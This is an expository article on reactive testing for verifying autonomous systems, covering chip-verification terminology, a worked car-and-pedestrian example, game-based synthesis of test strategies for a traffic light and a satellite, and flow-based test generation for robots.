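# Reactive test environments and the verification of autonomous systems

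## What a reactive test is and what it changes

Verification means determining whether a system meets its requirements. Engineers can sometimes do this with a mathematical proof. More often they test the system by placing it in a situation, observing what it does, and comparing that with the requirements.

Autonomous systems make this harder. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that receives a goal and decides for itself how to reach it, with little human intervention and in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. By that standard, a robot on an assembly line is automated rather than autonomous, however clever its software, because the plant controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can foresee every decision. A self-driving car meets far too many situations to test them all,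 and it is hard even to guess which ones matter. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, starts from this difficulty of anticipating failures when designing a test.

In an ordinary scripted test, the tester fixes the whole sequence of inputs before the run starts. In a reactive test, the tester instead supplies a program, called a test agent, that observes the system during the run and chooses its next move accordingly. The agent might simulate a pedestrian, driver or user. It can steer a run towards awkward situations that a script would miss, but the tester no longer knows in advance what the system will face.

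### Terms from chip verification

Much of the vocabulary comes from the verification of microchips, where a design error found after manufacture is very expensive. *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (Bennett and Eder, 2025) cites estimates that verification takes up to 70% of a chip project's development time. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) applies chip verification methods to robots, on the grounds that robot code, like a chip, consists of many modules all active at once.

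The system being verified is called the system under test (chip engineers also say "design under verification"). The testbench is everything the system interacts with during the test. Araiza-Illan and colleagues divide it into four parts. A test generator produces the stimuli, a driver translates them into signals the system can receive, a checker examines the response for failures, and a coverage collector records how much the tests have exercised.

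The checker evaluates requirements, called assertions, during the run. Many assertions have a precondition, the situation in which they apply. For example, one assertion might be that if a pedestrian steps into a car's path far enough ahead for the car to stop, the car must not hit the pedestrian. A run in which nobody steps out satisfies this assertion without testing it. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019), in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, therefore call a test successful when it brings about the precondition, whatever the car does next.

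Chip engineers usually let a generator choose at least some of their test inputs at random, within constraints. The generator's random numbers come from a formula that computes a long, irregular series from one starting number, the seed. The same seed always yields the same series, so engineers get varied tests that they can repeat. Bennett and Eder distinguish the test-template (the constraints, the seed and whatever else the generator needs) from the instantiated test, which is the sequence of inputs that the generator produces for the system. The template completely determines the instantiated test in scripted testing, but not in reactive testing.

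Coverage is the share of a declared set of items that the tests have exercised. Structural coverage takes its items from the design itself, such as the branches in its code, and tools can list them automatically. Functional coverage takes its items from the specification, and the verification team usually lists them by hand. One common form is the cross-product, in which each combination of several values counts as one item. A test can execute a line of code without revealing that the line is wrong, and a handwritten list omits whatever its writers did not think of. Bennett and Eder therefore warn that full coverage of both kinds does not guarantee a design free of bugs. Coverage figures are mainly useful for showing what the tests have not yet exercised.

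### Who responds to whom

The word "responder" has two opposite uses. Chance and colleagues apply it to the system under test, a car that reacts to stimuli from its surroundings while trying to reach a destination and obey the traffic rules. Chip-testing handbooks apply it to the test environment. Verification Academy's *Slave Sequences (Responders)*, for example, uses it for the part of the testbench that answers events instead of initiating them. Both uses make sense when the testbench is reactive, because each side then responds to the other.

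Reactive stimuli are ordinary in chip testing. Cummings, Chambers and DOnofrio, in *UVM Reactive Stimulus Techniques*, define them as commands that depend on feedback from the design, and give the example of a memory buffer that holds 16 entries. The testbench mostly writes to the buffer, with some reads mixed in, until the buffer signals that it is full, and then mostly reads until it signals that it is empty. Because the mixture is random, nobody knows beforehand how many commands this will take. A script of fixed length might stop before the buffer is full, which is the state an engineer most wants to test, since a faulty buffer may overwrite its contents on the next write.

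In that example the testbench reacts to reach a goal, but sometimes it has to react simply because the design has sent a request. In *Mastering Reactive Slaves in UVM*, Litterick and Montesano (2016) describe designs that send requests at times the tester often cannot predict, for example because the chip is running its own internal program. The testbench must then respond on demand. They consider a component whose responses are unrelated to the requests, but reject it because the tester could hardly create a meaningful scenario that way.

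Robot testers want simulated people and traffic to respond plausibly to what the robot does, and also to steer the test towards a particular situation. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses the term "online testing" for calculating each input during the run, and notes that agents can steer a run towards goals such as higher coverage.

### Agency in the test environment

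In the lecture slides *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Kerstin Eder, who works on verification at the University of Bristol, argues that however clever a robot is, its test environment has to reflect the agency that the robot will meet in use. A robot that will work among people should be tested with something that behaves a little like people. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, restates a further point from a book chapter that Eder published in 2021. Agency in the test environment makes testing harder because reactions are not predetermined, but without it the test could not adjust to the observed behaviour and keep working towards its verification goal.

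The lack of a predetermined reaction affects checking as well as planning. With a script, an engineer can write the expected output next to each input. In a reactive test, the inputs do not exist until the run is under way, so the engineer cannot write the expected outputs in advance. The checker has to rely on assertions that hold for any run. Araiza-Illan and colleagues ask for such test-independent checkers, although they do so because a machine generates the tests.

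Chance and colleagues divide agents into three levels of agency. The lowest level is passive agents, such as obstacles. The next is active agents with simple goals, such as pedestrians who move as part of a group. The highest is rational agents, which perceive their surroundings, reason from a model of the situation, plan, and communicate with other agents.

Franco-Vivo's simulated pedestrians show what some of these degrees amount to in code. One type of pedestrian starts to cross as soon as the car comes within a threshold distance $d$. With the pedestrian at $(x, y)$ and the car at $(x_c, y_c)$, the condition is

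$$\sqrt{(x-x_c)^2+(y-y_c)^2} < d.$$

Another type adds a vote, so that only one of several pedestrians near the car crosses. The most elaborate type predicts how the scene will develop and picks the movement with the lowest penalty, which rises with distance from the car, time spent on the road and each change of direction. The distance term draws the pedestrian towards the car, while the other two discourage zigzagging that no real pedestrian would do. In the Bristol experiments with simulated pedestrians, even the plain distance rule beat random movement, so a planner is not always necessary.

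An agent can move without being reactive. If a pedestrian wanders at random and ignores the car, the tester could compute the entire walk from the seed before the run and store it as a script. A test can also be non-reactive even when agents helped generate it. In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) had a group of software agents, one of them standing in for the robot, interact in a model, then recorded the environment's side of the interaction and used it to test the real robot code. The agents reacted to a model of the robot, but the robot itself faced a fixed sequence.

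### The loop as a formula

Let $x_t$ be the input that the testbench sends at step $t$, let $y_t$ be the system's output at that step, and let $s$ be the seed. Then

$$x_{t+1} = T(s;\, y_1, \dots, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = S(x_1, \dots, x_{t+1}).$$

$T$ is the test strategy, the rule that maps what the testbench has observed so far to the next input, and $S$ is the system under test. The first input depends only on the seed. The system turns that input into the first output, which the strategy uses to produce the second input, and so on. A scripted test is the special case in which $T$ ignores the outputs $y$.

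The recorded sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ is the trace of the run. In a scripted test, every system receives the same inputs once $s$ is fixed. In a reactive test, each input after the first depends on earlier outputs, and those outputs depend on $S$, so the test environment and $S$ together determine the inputs as well as the outputs.

Suppose the developers replace $S$ with a new version and the tester keeps both $T$ and the seed $s$, which fixes only $T$'s random choices. The two traces agree up to the first step at which the outputs differ. The input at that step is still the same, because $T$ has so far received identical outputs. From the next step on, $T$ works from a different history, and the inputs can differ too if $T$ responds differently to the two histories. A crude strategy may not do so for quite a while.

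The formula simplifies by assuming that $S$ always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Some systems contain randomness, and some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated, so the same pair can yield different traces.

### A car, a pedestrian and 50 metres

In an invented example, a car starts 50 m from a crossing line and holds its speed until something causes it to brake. A script makes a pedestrian step out at the line after 3 s. At 10 m/s, the car has covered 30 m by then and is 20 m, or 2 s, from the line, so this is a reasonable test of its braking.

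The developers then release a more cautious version that drives at 5 m/s. After 3 s it is still 35 m from the line and needs another 7 s to get there. If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s across a lane 6 m wide (the values in the simulation by Chance and colleagues), the lane is clear after 4.3 s. The car can then pass the test without braking, so the test is wasted, but the result sheet doesn't show this.

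So the tester changes the rule to have the pedestrian step out when the car is 20 m from the line. The faster version reaches that point after 3 s, as before. The cautious one reaches it after 6 s, so the encounter happens again. The last column of the table gives the constant deceleration needed to stop the car at the line, ignoring reaction time. It is calculated as speed squared divided by twice the distance.

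| Car's speed | Rule for the pedestrian | Steps out after | Car's distance | Time to the line | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | after 3 s | 3 s | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | after 3 s | 3 s | 35 m | 7 s | 0.36 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | car at 20 m | 3 s | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | car at 20 m | 6 s | 20 m | 4 s | 0.63 m/s² |

The last row shows that the rule restores only the distance of the encounter. The cautious car is 4 s from the line instead of 2 s, and the pedestrian is nearly across by the time it arrives. A tester who wants the same time to the line must make the pedestrian wait until the car is 10 m away, after 8 s. For equally hard braking, the pedestrian must wait until the car is 5 m away, after 9 s. Which of these counts as "the same test" depends on what the test is for, and whoever writes $T$ has to decide.

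A tester could replace the reactive pedestrian here with ten scripts in which the pedestrian steps out after 1, 2, ..., 10 s, since these include the 6 s that suits the cautious car. This works well for one pedestrian, but three pedestrians with independent timings already require 1,000 runs for each version of the car, most of them uninformative. If the car also changes speed in ways the tester cannot predict, the tester does not know which timings to try. Reactive stimuli are useful mostly because they reduce the number of runs needed, and they become more useful as the system becomes less predictable.

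### Repeating a run and confirming a result

Repeatability means that rerunning the same system in the same test setup gives the same trace. Reproducibility means that another run, or another team, reaches the same conclusion, even if the traces differ. In the crossing example, one property holds without the other. Usage in the literature varies. Franco-Vivo, for example, uses "reproducibility" when a fixed seed restores the same starting positions.

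With the reactive pedestrian, the test of each version of the car is repeatable as long as the simulator behaves consistently. If the cautious car is run again, the pedestrian steps out after 6 s again. Between versions, the stimulus changes from 3 s to 6 s, even though the seed and the rule stay the same. The scripted pedestrian gives both versions the same stimulus, but for one of them the test supports no useful conclusion about braking. A finding such as "this car stops for a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead" can be reproducible without any matching traces, because another team could confirm it with a different simulator and a different pedestrian.

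Testers can hold a system that contains chance to a weaker standard than identical traces. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists eight assumptions behind established test methods that such AI systems put in doubt. One is that testers can specify the inputs when they design the test, which a reactive testbench gives up by design. Another is that repeated trials under fixed conditions are independent draws from a stable process. Under that assumption, traces can differ between trials as long as the probabilities stay the same.

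The difference between versions makes a changed verdict hard to interpret. Suppose the 10 m/s car passes the reactive test and the cautious one fails. The new software may be worse at braking, or the pedestrian's later entrance may have exposed a fault that the old version had too. The tester cannot tell which from the verdict alone. This differs from a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed, because here the car changed.

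A saved trace helps with part of this. If the system is deterministic, its outputs depend only on its inputs, so a tester can replay the inputs from the failed run to the same version as a script and reproduce the failure for a developer to debug. The script may not work for other versions, however. With the faster car, it sends the pedestrian out after 6 s, one second after the car has crossed the line. Any repair that changes the car's speed can cause the same problem. Testers therefore have to keep the rule and the seed to compare versions, and the trace and the exact version of the system that produced it to examine a failure.

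Coverage raises a similar problem, because runs of the same test description can fill different coverage items. If the team has declared the item "pedestrian steps out with the car 20 m away", both reactive runs fill it. If the item is "pedestrian steps out less than 3 s before the car arrives", only the faster car's run does. In a cross-product of speed and distance, the two runs fill separate cells, 10 m/s at 20 m and 5 m/s at 20 m, while the wasted scripted run fills a third, 5 m/s at 35 m, which the team may never have wanted. Chance and colleagues did not have to choose between distance and time, because their car always drives at 9 m/s. At that speed, their precondition that the pedestrian is between 12 and 21 m ahead is equivalent to 1.33 to 2.33 s.

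A team using scripted stimuli can work out before the run at least which input combinations it will cover, but with reactive stimuli it has to get this from the trace. Testers who choose their steps during the run also need coverage criteria designed for that way of testing. In the crossing example, the instruction "step out at 20 m" and the seed are the same for both cars, so the coverage collector has to read the speed from the trace to assign each run to its cell.

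## A traffic-light controller and a satellite: tests computed as strategies

In the crossing example, a tester could write the pedestrian's rule by hand. If a system is small and its requirements are precise, a program can compute the rule instead. Bloem, Fey and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing adaptive test strategies from temporal logic specifications*, developed a way to do this and tried it on part of a satellite. Their method is meant for systems still under development, when engineers have settled the requirements but not the exact behaviour. Each computed rule, or strategy, is guaranteed to reveal a particular simple fault in any system that would otherwise meet the specification.

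### Testing as a game

The guarantee rests on treating a test as a two-player game. The tester picks an input and the system picks an output, repeatedly, until the tester stops and gives a verdict. In Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, the tester starts with a set of systems that might be inside the black box and wants to learn something about the actual one, such as whether it is correct. The system player picks one system from the set and, if that system can respond to the same input in several ways, also picks its outputs. The tester sees only the outputs. A winning strategy for the tester leads to the right verdict whatever the system player picks.

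Yannakakis calls a scripted test "preset" and a reactive one "adaptive". Suppose the tester has a complete diagram of a deterministic machine with $n$ states and $d$ possible inputs, but doesn't know which state the machine starts in. An algorithm can determine in about $dn \log n$ steps whether an adaptive test can identify the starting state, and if one can, a test with on the order of $n^2$ inputs is enough. A preset test may need exponentially many inputs, and deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

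Adaptive tests become harder to find than preset tests when the machine has several possible answers to the same input. In *Distinguishing Tests for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Machines*, Alur, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) proved that deciding whether a preset test exists is still PSPACE-complete, but deciding whether an adaptive test exists is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for the adaptive problem needs exponential time on some machines. This is not a reason to prefer scripts, because a script is a strategy that ignores the outputs, so an adaptive test exists wherever a preset one does.

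Yannakakis leaves open whether to treat the system player as helping the tester, opposing the tester or moving at random. Bloem and colleagues treat it as an opponent in order to cover every system that the specification allows. If the tester can beat an opponent who picks the most awkward of these systems, the tester can beat them all.

### The traffic light

Their introductory example is a controller for the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A sensor detects whether a car is waiting on the farm road, and the controller operates the two traffic lights and a camera. The camera should photograph cars that make a fast start, racing off the moment the farm road's light turns green. During a test, the tester controls the sensor signal.

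Let $c$ mean that a car is waiting on the farm road, $h$ that the highway has a green light, $f$ that the farm road has one, and $p$ that the camera takes a picture. In temporal logic, the operator $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step from now on", $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some step, now or later", and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". In this notation, the four requirements are as follows.

| Requirement | In temporal logic |
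|---|---|
| 1. The two lights are never green together. | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(h \wedge f)$ |
| 2. If a car is waiting on the farm road, its light eventually turns green. | $\mathsf{G}(c \rightarrow \mathsf{F} f)$ |
| 3. If no car is waiting there, the highway's light eventually turns green. | $\mathsf{G}(\neg c \rightarrow \mathsf{F} h)$ |
| 4. The camera takes a picture exactly when a car has made a fast start. | $\mathsf{G}\big((\neg f \wedge \mathsf{X}(c \wedge f) \wedge \mathsf{XX}\neg c) \leftrightarrow \mathsf{XXX}\, p\big)$ |

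The last formula describes a fast start over three steps. The farm road's light is not green, then it is green with a car waiting, and then the car has gone. The picture is due one step later.

To test the camera, a tester has to produce a fast start by removing the car just after the light changes. But requirement 2 contains no deadline, so the tester can't know when the light will change. Any script of 1,000 steps, for example, will fail to trigger the camera of a controller that keeps the highway green for 1,001 steps before starting to serve the farm road, even though that controller meets all four requirements. For any one deterministic controller, some script would test the camera, but no single script would do so for all of them.

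A strategy with three states solves the problem by waiting for each light change:

- In state 1 it signals that no car is waiting, until the highway's light is green. Requirement 3 guarantees that this will happen, and requirement 1 that the farm road's light is then not green.
- In state 2 it signals a waiting car until the farm road's light turns green, which requirement 2 guarantees.
- In state 3 it removes the car, and then returns to state 1.

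Here is an invented run against a controller that takes three steps to react to the car.

| Step | Strategy's state | Car waiting | Green light | Picture due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | farm road | |
| 2 | 1 | no | highway | |
| 3 | 2 | yes | highway | |
| 4 | 2 | yes | highway | |
| 5 | 2 | yes | farm road | |
| 6 | 3 | no | farm road | |
| 7 | 1 | no | highway | yes |

If no picture comes at step 7, the camera or its control is faulty. The same strategy would just spend longer in state 2 against the controller that stalls for 1,001 steps.

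### From a specification to a strategy

This strategy is easy enough to work out by hand. Bloem and colleagues want a program to find such strategies for specifications too intricate for that. The program receives the specification and a fault model, which describes how an output goes wrong. For example, the camera signal might be stuck at "no picture" or flip to the opposite of its correct value.

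The fault model also fixes how often the fault occurs. There are four options:

- $\mathsf{F}$: the fault occurs at least once.
- $\mathsf{GF}$: it keeps recurring, with gaps of any length.
- $\mathsf{FG}$: it sets in at some point and then stays.
- $\mathsf{G}$: it is there from the start and stays.

A permanent fault also counts as a fault that sets in and stays, one that keeps recurring, and one that occurs at least once. A strategy guaranteed to expose a rare fault will therefore also expose more persistent versions of it, so by default the method targets the least persistent fault that it can guarantee to reveal.

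How weak that is depends on the specification, as the camera shows. If its signal is stuck at "no picture" from the start, one pass through the three states reveals the fault. If it gets stuck later, the tester has to keep triggering the camera, which the strategy does because it returns to state 1. A signal that sticks now and then could do so only at steps where no picture was due. The fault would then have no visible effect, and no strategy is guaranteed to find it. A flipped signal is much easier to catch because requirement 4 determines the camera signal completely from the fourth step onwards. Any flip from then on breaks the requirement, so a recurring flip will show up whatever the tester does. A single flip might still fall within the first three steps, where requirement 4 does not apply.

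The computation itself uses reactive synthesis, a family of algorithms that normally take a specification and construct a system that satisfies it however its surroundings behave. Here the roles are reversed. The algorithm constructs the tester, and the faulty system counts as the surroundings. Let $x$ stand for the inputs, $\hat{y}$ for the outputs that the system would have given without the fault, and $y$ for the outputs that the tester sees. With $\varphi$ for the specification and $\delta$ for the fault model, the strategy has to make the following true in every run:

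$$\big(\varphi(x, \hat{y}) \wedge \delta(\hat{y}, y)\big) \rightarrow \neg\varphi(x, y).$$

In words, if the underlying system is correct and the fault occurs, then the visible behaviour must break the specification. The strategy can't depend on $\hat{y}$, because a real tester never sees it. Bloem and colleagues therefore need synthesis with partial information, which produces strategies that use only what the tester can observe. This also means that the specification need not determine every output. Where several outputs are acceptable, the strategy has to work for all of them, and for anything that might happen in the part of the surroundings the tester doesn't control.

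### A hostile system or a fair one

Other researchers in testing theory make an assumption more favorable to the tester, called fairness. In *Applying adaptive test cases to nondeterministic implementations*, Hierons (2005) assumes that there is a number $k$ such that applying any input sequence $k$ times shows every response the system can give to it. He takes the assumption from a 1994 paper by Luo, von Bochmann and Petrenko. Under this assumption, testers can skip a planned test if the recorded traces already contain every possible response to it, because running it would add nothing.

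The value of $k$ is hard to know, so Hierons also gives a version with probabilities. He assumes that whenever a system can give some response at a given step, it does so with probability at least $p$. A particular trace of length $L$ that the system can produce then appears in one run with probability at least $p^L$, and $m$ runs all miss it with probability at most $(1-p^L)^m$. To keep the chance of missing it below $\delta$ (here a small probability, not the fault model), the tester needs

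$$m \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-p^L)}$$

runs. With $p = 1/2$ and a 1% chance of missing the trace, that comes to 35 runs for a trace of 3 steps, 4,714 for 10 steps and about 4.8 million for 20. With no assumption at all, Hierons shows, the tester can be sure of having seen everything only after observing every trace that the test could produce on any system whatever. If this particular system can't produce one of them, that never happens.

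Fairness and hostility largely concern different things. Yannakakis distinguishes freedom in the specification, which leaves developers several acceptable choices, from freedom in the system, whose behaviour may vary between runs because, for example, several processes run in parallel. Fairness is an assumption about variation between runs. Suppose a script keeps a car at the crossing for ten steps and then removes it. If the controller's timing varies and the light sometimes turns green at the tenth step, enough repetitions will trigger the camera. If the controller always takes seven steps, the script fails every time. The fairness assumption still holds, because the runs have produced every behaviour the controller is capable of. The three-state strategy triggers both cameras in a single run.

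Petrenko and Yevtushenko (2011), in *Adaptive Testing of Deterministic Implementations Specified by Nondeterministic FSMs*, study this combination of a predictable system and a permissive specification. (An FSM is a finite state machine, a diagram of states with transitions between them.) They ask which states of the specification a tester can be sure to reach in every correct implementation. Their algorithm starts with a collection containing only the target state and works backwards. It adds a state if some input leads from that state into the collection, whichever permitted output the system gives, and it stops when it can add no more. If the collection then includes the starting state, the tester can be sure to reach the target.

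In their own example with four states, the tester who wants to reach state 2 applies input *a*. If the output is 1, the machine has reached state 2. If it is 0, the tester applies *c* and then *b*, which takes the machine there by a longer route. These strategies never wait in a loop, so they need at most $n-1$ inputs for a specification with $n$ states. This bound would not apply to the traffic light, because "eventually" sets no limit on the waiting.

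Petrenko and Yevtushenko also get a stronger verdict than Bloem and colleagues. An implementation passes their test if and only if it fully conforms to the specification, whereas a strategy for a stuck camera checks only the camera. The stronger verdict requires assuming that the implementation has no more than a known number of states.

A tester who treats the system as a hostile opponent must still decide what happens when the tester tries to send an input just as the system is about to produce an output. *Tester versus Bug* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2018) lists four assumptions from the literature: the input always gets through, the output always comes first, either may happen with no guarantee, or the input gets through after finitely many attempts. Its example is a machine that can print and scan at once. If outputs always come first, the print job finishes before the tester can start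 a scan, so no test can reach the state with both jobs running. If inputs eventually get through, a test can reach that state after a few tries. Van den Bos and Stoelinga say that none of the four assumptions is best in general, and concede that treating the system as an enemy is too pessimistic anyway.

In *Play to Test*, Blass, Gurevich and colleagues (2005) treat the system under test as nature, an opponent with no goal, rather than as an enemy. They compute good strategies with methods for decision problems under known probabilities, and Microsoft Research built these methods into its testing tool Spec Explorer. The approach works well when the tester has measured how the system usually behaves. Early in development such measurements usually don't exist, so the probabilities would be guesses.

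### The Eu:CROPIS satellite

Bloem and colleagues tried their method on a real specification for the onboard fault-handling component of Eu:CROPIS, a small research satellite that the German Aerospace Center launched in December 2018 to grow tomatoes in orbit. Such components detect that a unit has failed, restart it or switch to a spare, and put the satellite into a safe mode if nothing else works. They are awkward to test because they do little until something goes wrong, and engineers can't reach the satellite to repair a mistake.

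The experiments showed that the method can handle an industrial specification. Computing a strategy takes effort because the algorithm has to establish that the strategy works against every behavior the specification permits. But engineers only need to compute each strategy once, and can then use it on every later version of the software as long as the requirements stay the same.

Bloem and colleagues compared the strategies with random tests, using code coverage and mutation coverage, which is the share of small errors planted in copies of a program that the tests detect. The strategies could detect bugs that random testing has difficulty finding. This matters because the formal guarantee covers only the fault in the fault model, and real bugs are rarely that simple. The team argues that a test sensitive to simple faults will also detect more complex ones. This is the usual justification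 for planting small errors, although results from planted errors can only support the argument, not prove it.

Random testing is also a weak baseline for this component. It would do quite well at the traffic light. If the controller turns the farm road's light green while a car is waiting, and the tester tosses a coin at each step to decide whether a car is there, half of those light changes produce a fast start. Random testing probably does much worse on fault handling, where interesting behaviour may require several particular errors in a particular order. An engineer who knows the component would presumably aim for those sequences too, so comparing against that engineer's tests would show more about what the synthesis adds.

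### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee concerns runs of unlimited length, but real tests have to end. Suppose the farm road's light stays red. The strategy remains in state 2, and nothing the tester has seen violates requirement 2, because the light might still turn green at the next step. The tester can set a time limit, but then risks failing a controller that is correct but slow. A missing picture, by contrast, violates requirement 4 at a definite step.

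In theory, a tester can use a bound on the system's size to decide how long to wait. While the strategy waits in state 2, the controller receives the same input at every step. A deterministic controller with at most $N$ internal states must therefore turn the light green within $N$ steps or repeat itself forever, so the tester can safely give a verdict after $N$ steps. But a single 32-bit counter has more than four billion states, and at a thousand steps per second the wait would last about 50 days. Putting deadlines into the requirements is more practical, if the engineers are willing to commit to them.

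The specification must also be strong enough for a test strategy to exist. If the engineers drop requirement 2, a controller may keep the farm road's light red forever, and no strategy can guarantee triggering the camera. If they weaken requirement 4 so that it allows pictures only after a fast start but never requires them, a dead camera satisfies it. In both cases no strategy exists, which is a hint that a requirement is missing. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive testing for specification coverage and refinement in CPS models*, make refining the specification part of the testing method.

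Computing time is the most stubborn difficulty. In the worst case, the time for reactive synthesis grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. A mobile robot, whose position alone can take thousands of values, is a much larger problem than a traffic light. Allowing more kinds of fault adds to the difficulty. Yannakakis describes a machine built like a combination lock, which can be detected only after one particular input sequence. With $d$ inputs and $n$ states, the tester may have to try $d^{n-1}$ combinations, which is a million for ten inputs and seven states. Choosing each input in response to earlier outputs does not help, because the outputs reveal nothing about the combination until the lock opens.

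### Strategies that count on some help

Testers can avoid the long computation by not solving the game in advance. *Automated Requirements-Based Testing of Black-Box Reactive Systems* (2020) presents a tool that translates temporal-logic requirements into an automaton, a diagram that tracks which requirements are still pending. During the run, a test oracle checks each output and works out which states the automaton could be in, and an input generator uses those states to choose the next input. Without a strategy computed in advance, the test is not guaranteed to reach its goal against every permitted system.

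Five years after *Tester versus Bug*, van den Bos and Stoelinga returned to the problem of pessimism in *With a little help from your friends* (2023). They point out that a winning strategy gives no guidance when the tester can't be sure of winning, although some moves are still plainly better than others. They therefore add a special move called a Joker, which lets the tester choose the system's response as well as the input. The algorithm looks for a strategy that reaches the goal with the fewest Jokers.

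Without requirement 2, the traffic-light tester would need the system's help once, to turn the farm road's light green while the car is waiting. Nobody can play a Joker against a real system, so in an actual test the tester sends the Joker's input and hopes for the right response. If the system responds differently, the strategy continues from the state the run has reached, provided that the goal is still reachable. The number of Jokers then measures how often the tester relies on the system to respond as hoped.

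Choosing moves at random can reduce the tester's reliance on this luck. Van den Bos and Stoelinga use a game in which both players choose heads or tails each round and the tester wins once the choices match. A tester with a fixed plan needs a Joker, because the opponent could always choose the other side. If the tester tosses a coin each round instead, the Joker is unnecessary, because the probability that the choices have not yet matched approaches zero as the rounds continue.

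They derived tests from such strategies for four classes of case studies and compared them with random testing. The derived tests reached their goals more often and in fewer steps. As with the satellite, random testing was the only baseline, but the result supports no longer treating the system as a hostile opponent when the goal is to reach a situation it has no reason to avoid.

*Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (2020) extends the cooperative approach to systems that combine software with physical processes, where inputs and outputs are continuous quantities such as speed or temperature. The method translates requirements about these signals into an automaton and marks parts of it as coverage items, so the tester aims to exercise the whole specification instead of exposing one fault. For each item not yet covered, it sets up a game in which the system may cooperate, and uses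 numerical optimisation to find inputs that steer the run to that item. This extends the game approach to continuous systems, but without the certainty that Bloem and colleagues had for their traffic light.

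## Robots tested with obstacles that react to their moves

The traffic-light tester could wait for a green light because the specification requires the controller to provide one. A mobile robot is rarely required to enter the situation a tester wants to see. For example, a tester may want to know whether a robot refuels in time when its tank is low. A sensible route planner keeps the tank from getting low, so the robot can complete its task in every run without facing that situation. Those passes are not evidence that the robot would refuel in time, just as the cautious car's pass was not evidence about its braking.

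In *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems* (2024), Graebener, Badithela and colleagues, most of them at the California Institute of Technology, test a robot by changing its surroundings while it moves. They write two specifications for each test. The system objective is the robot's own task, such as reaching a goal without running out of fuel. The test objective, which is hidden from the robot, is what the tester wants to happen on the way, such as the robot running low on fuel or walking over rough ground. A program then works out which of the robot's moves to block, and when, so that the robot cannot complete its task without also fulfilling the test objective.

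They call this setting semi-cooperative. A well-designed robot cooperates with the tester by trying to reach its own goal, but it doesn't know the test objective, so it neither pursues nor resists it. They also considered the fault models that Bloem and colleagues use, but argue that these become unmanageable when a fault involves many of a whole robot's outputs at once. The tester therefore describes a situation instead of a fault. This gives a weaker guarantee, because the test brings the robot into the situation but may not reveal a fault there.

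The test also has to be fair, meaning that a correct robot can pass it. The tester must not block a move that the robot has already begun, steer a test agent into the robot or close off every route to the goal. The tester also doesn't help the robot. It leaves open moves that would make the robot run out of fuel, and a robot that takes them is at fault for failing. The tester should block as little as possible, since a robot with only one move left has no decisions to make.

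### From two specifications to a graph

The computation starts from a model that lists the robot's possible states, the moves between them and the moves the tester can block. It doesn't use the robot's planner, so the same test works for any planner that keeps to the model.

The program first turns each objective into an automaton. The automaton for "cross rough ground at some point" needs only two states, "not yet" and "done". The program then combines the automata for the two objectives. If the robot's task is to reach a goal, the combined automaton has four states: neither objective done, only the rough ground crossed, only the goal reached, or both done.

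Next it combines these stages with the robot's possible moves into a graph in which each node records where the robot is and what it has done so far. The same cell of a floor plan can therefore appear several times, for example once for before the robot has crossed rough ground and once for after. Every possible run is a path through this graph that begins at the source, the robot's starting position. A successful run ends at a target, a node where the robot has completed its task. Intermediate nodes are those where the robot has met the test objective but not yet completed its task. The tester has to block every path from the source to a target that doesn't pass through an intermediate node.

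### Four walls on a small grid

Floras, an open-source Python package that implements the method, includes a worked example on a grid of 15 cells. The robot starts at S, has to reach either cell marked T, and can move up, down, left or right. The test objective is for the robot to visit at least one cell marked I, which could stand for rough ground.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
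| **A** | T | | I | | T |
| **B** | | | | | |
| **C** | I | | S | | I |

Without walls, the robot can walk from C3 through B3, B2 and A2 to the goal at A1 and never touch an I. Floras places walls between B1 and B2, between A2 and B2, between B4 and B5, and between A4 and A5. The robot can now reach A1 only from A2 or B1. It can get to A2 only through the I at A3, and to B1 only through the I at C1. It can reach the other goal, A5, only from B5, which it has to enter through the I at C5. That leaves three separate routes, and the robot can take any of them or wander first.

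Three walls around the starting cell would also have stopped every shortcut, with one wall fewer, but then the robot could not go anywhere. The program avoids such solutions by counting the remaining routes before it counts the walls. It treats the graph as a network of pipes in which each edge can carry one unit of flow. The maximum flow $F$ from source to target is then the number of routes that have no edge in common. With $E$ for the set of edges, and $d_e = 1$ if the tester blocks edge $e$ and 0 otherwise, the program maximises

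$$F - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} d_e.$$

$F$ is a whole number and the second term is a fraction, so an extra route always outweighs any saving in blocked edges. In the example, the best value is $3 - 30/154 \approx 2.805$. The four walls block 30 edges because the graph stores each move separately for each direction and each stage of progress.

To make sure that no shortcut survives, the program also gives every node $v$ outside the intermediate set a number $\mu_v$ between 0 and 1, subject to

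$$\mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{target}} \geq 1, \qquad d_{(u,v)} \geq \mu_u - \mu_v.$$

The source must therefore have the value 1 and the target 0. Along any shortcut, the value must drop from 1 to 0, and the second condition allows a drop only across a blocked edge. So every shortcut contains at least one blocked edge. This is true of any solution that satisfies the constraints, even one that the solver finds early and has not proved optimal. An optimal solution is needed only to show that the test restricts the robot as little as possible.

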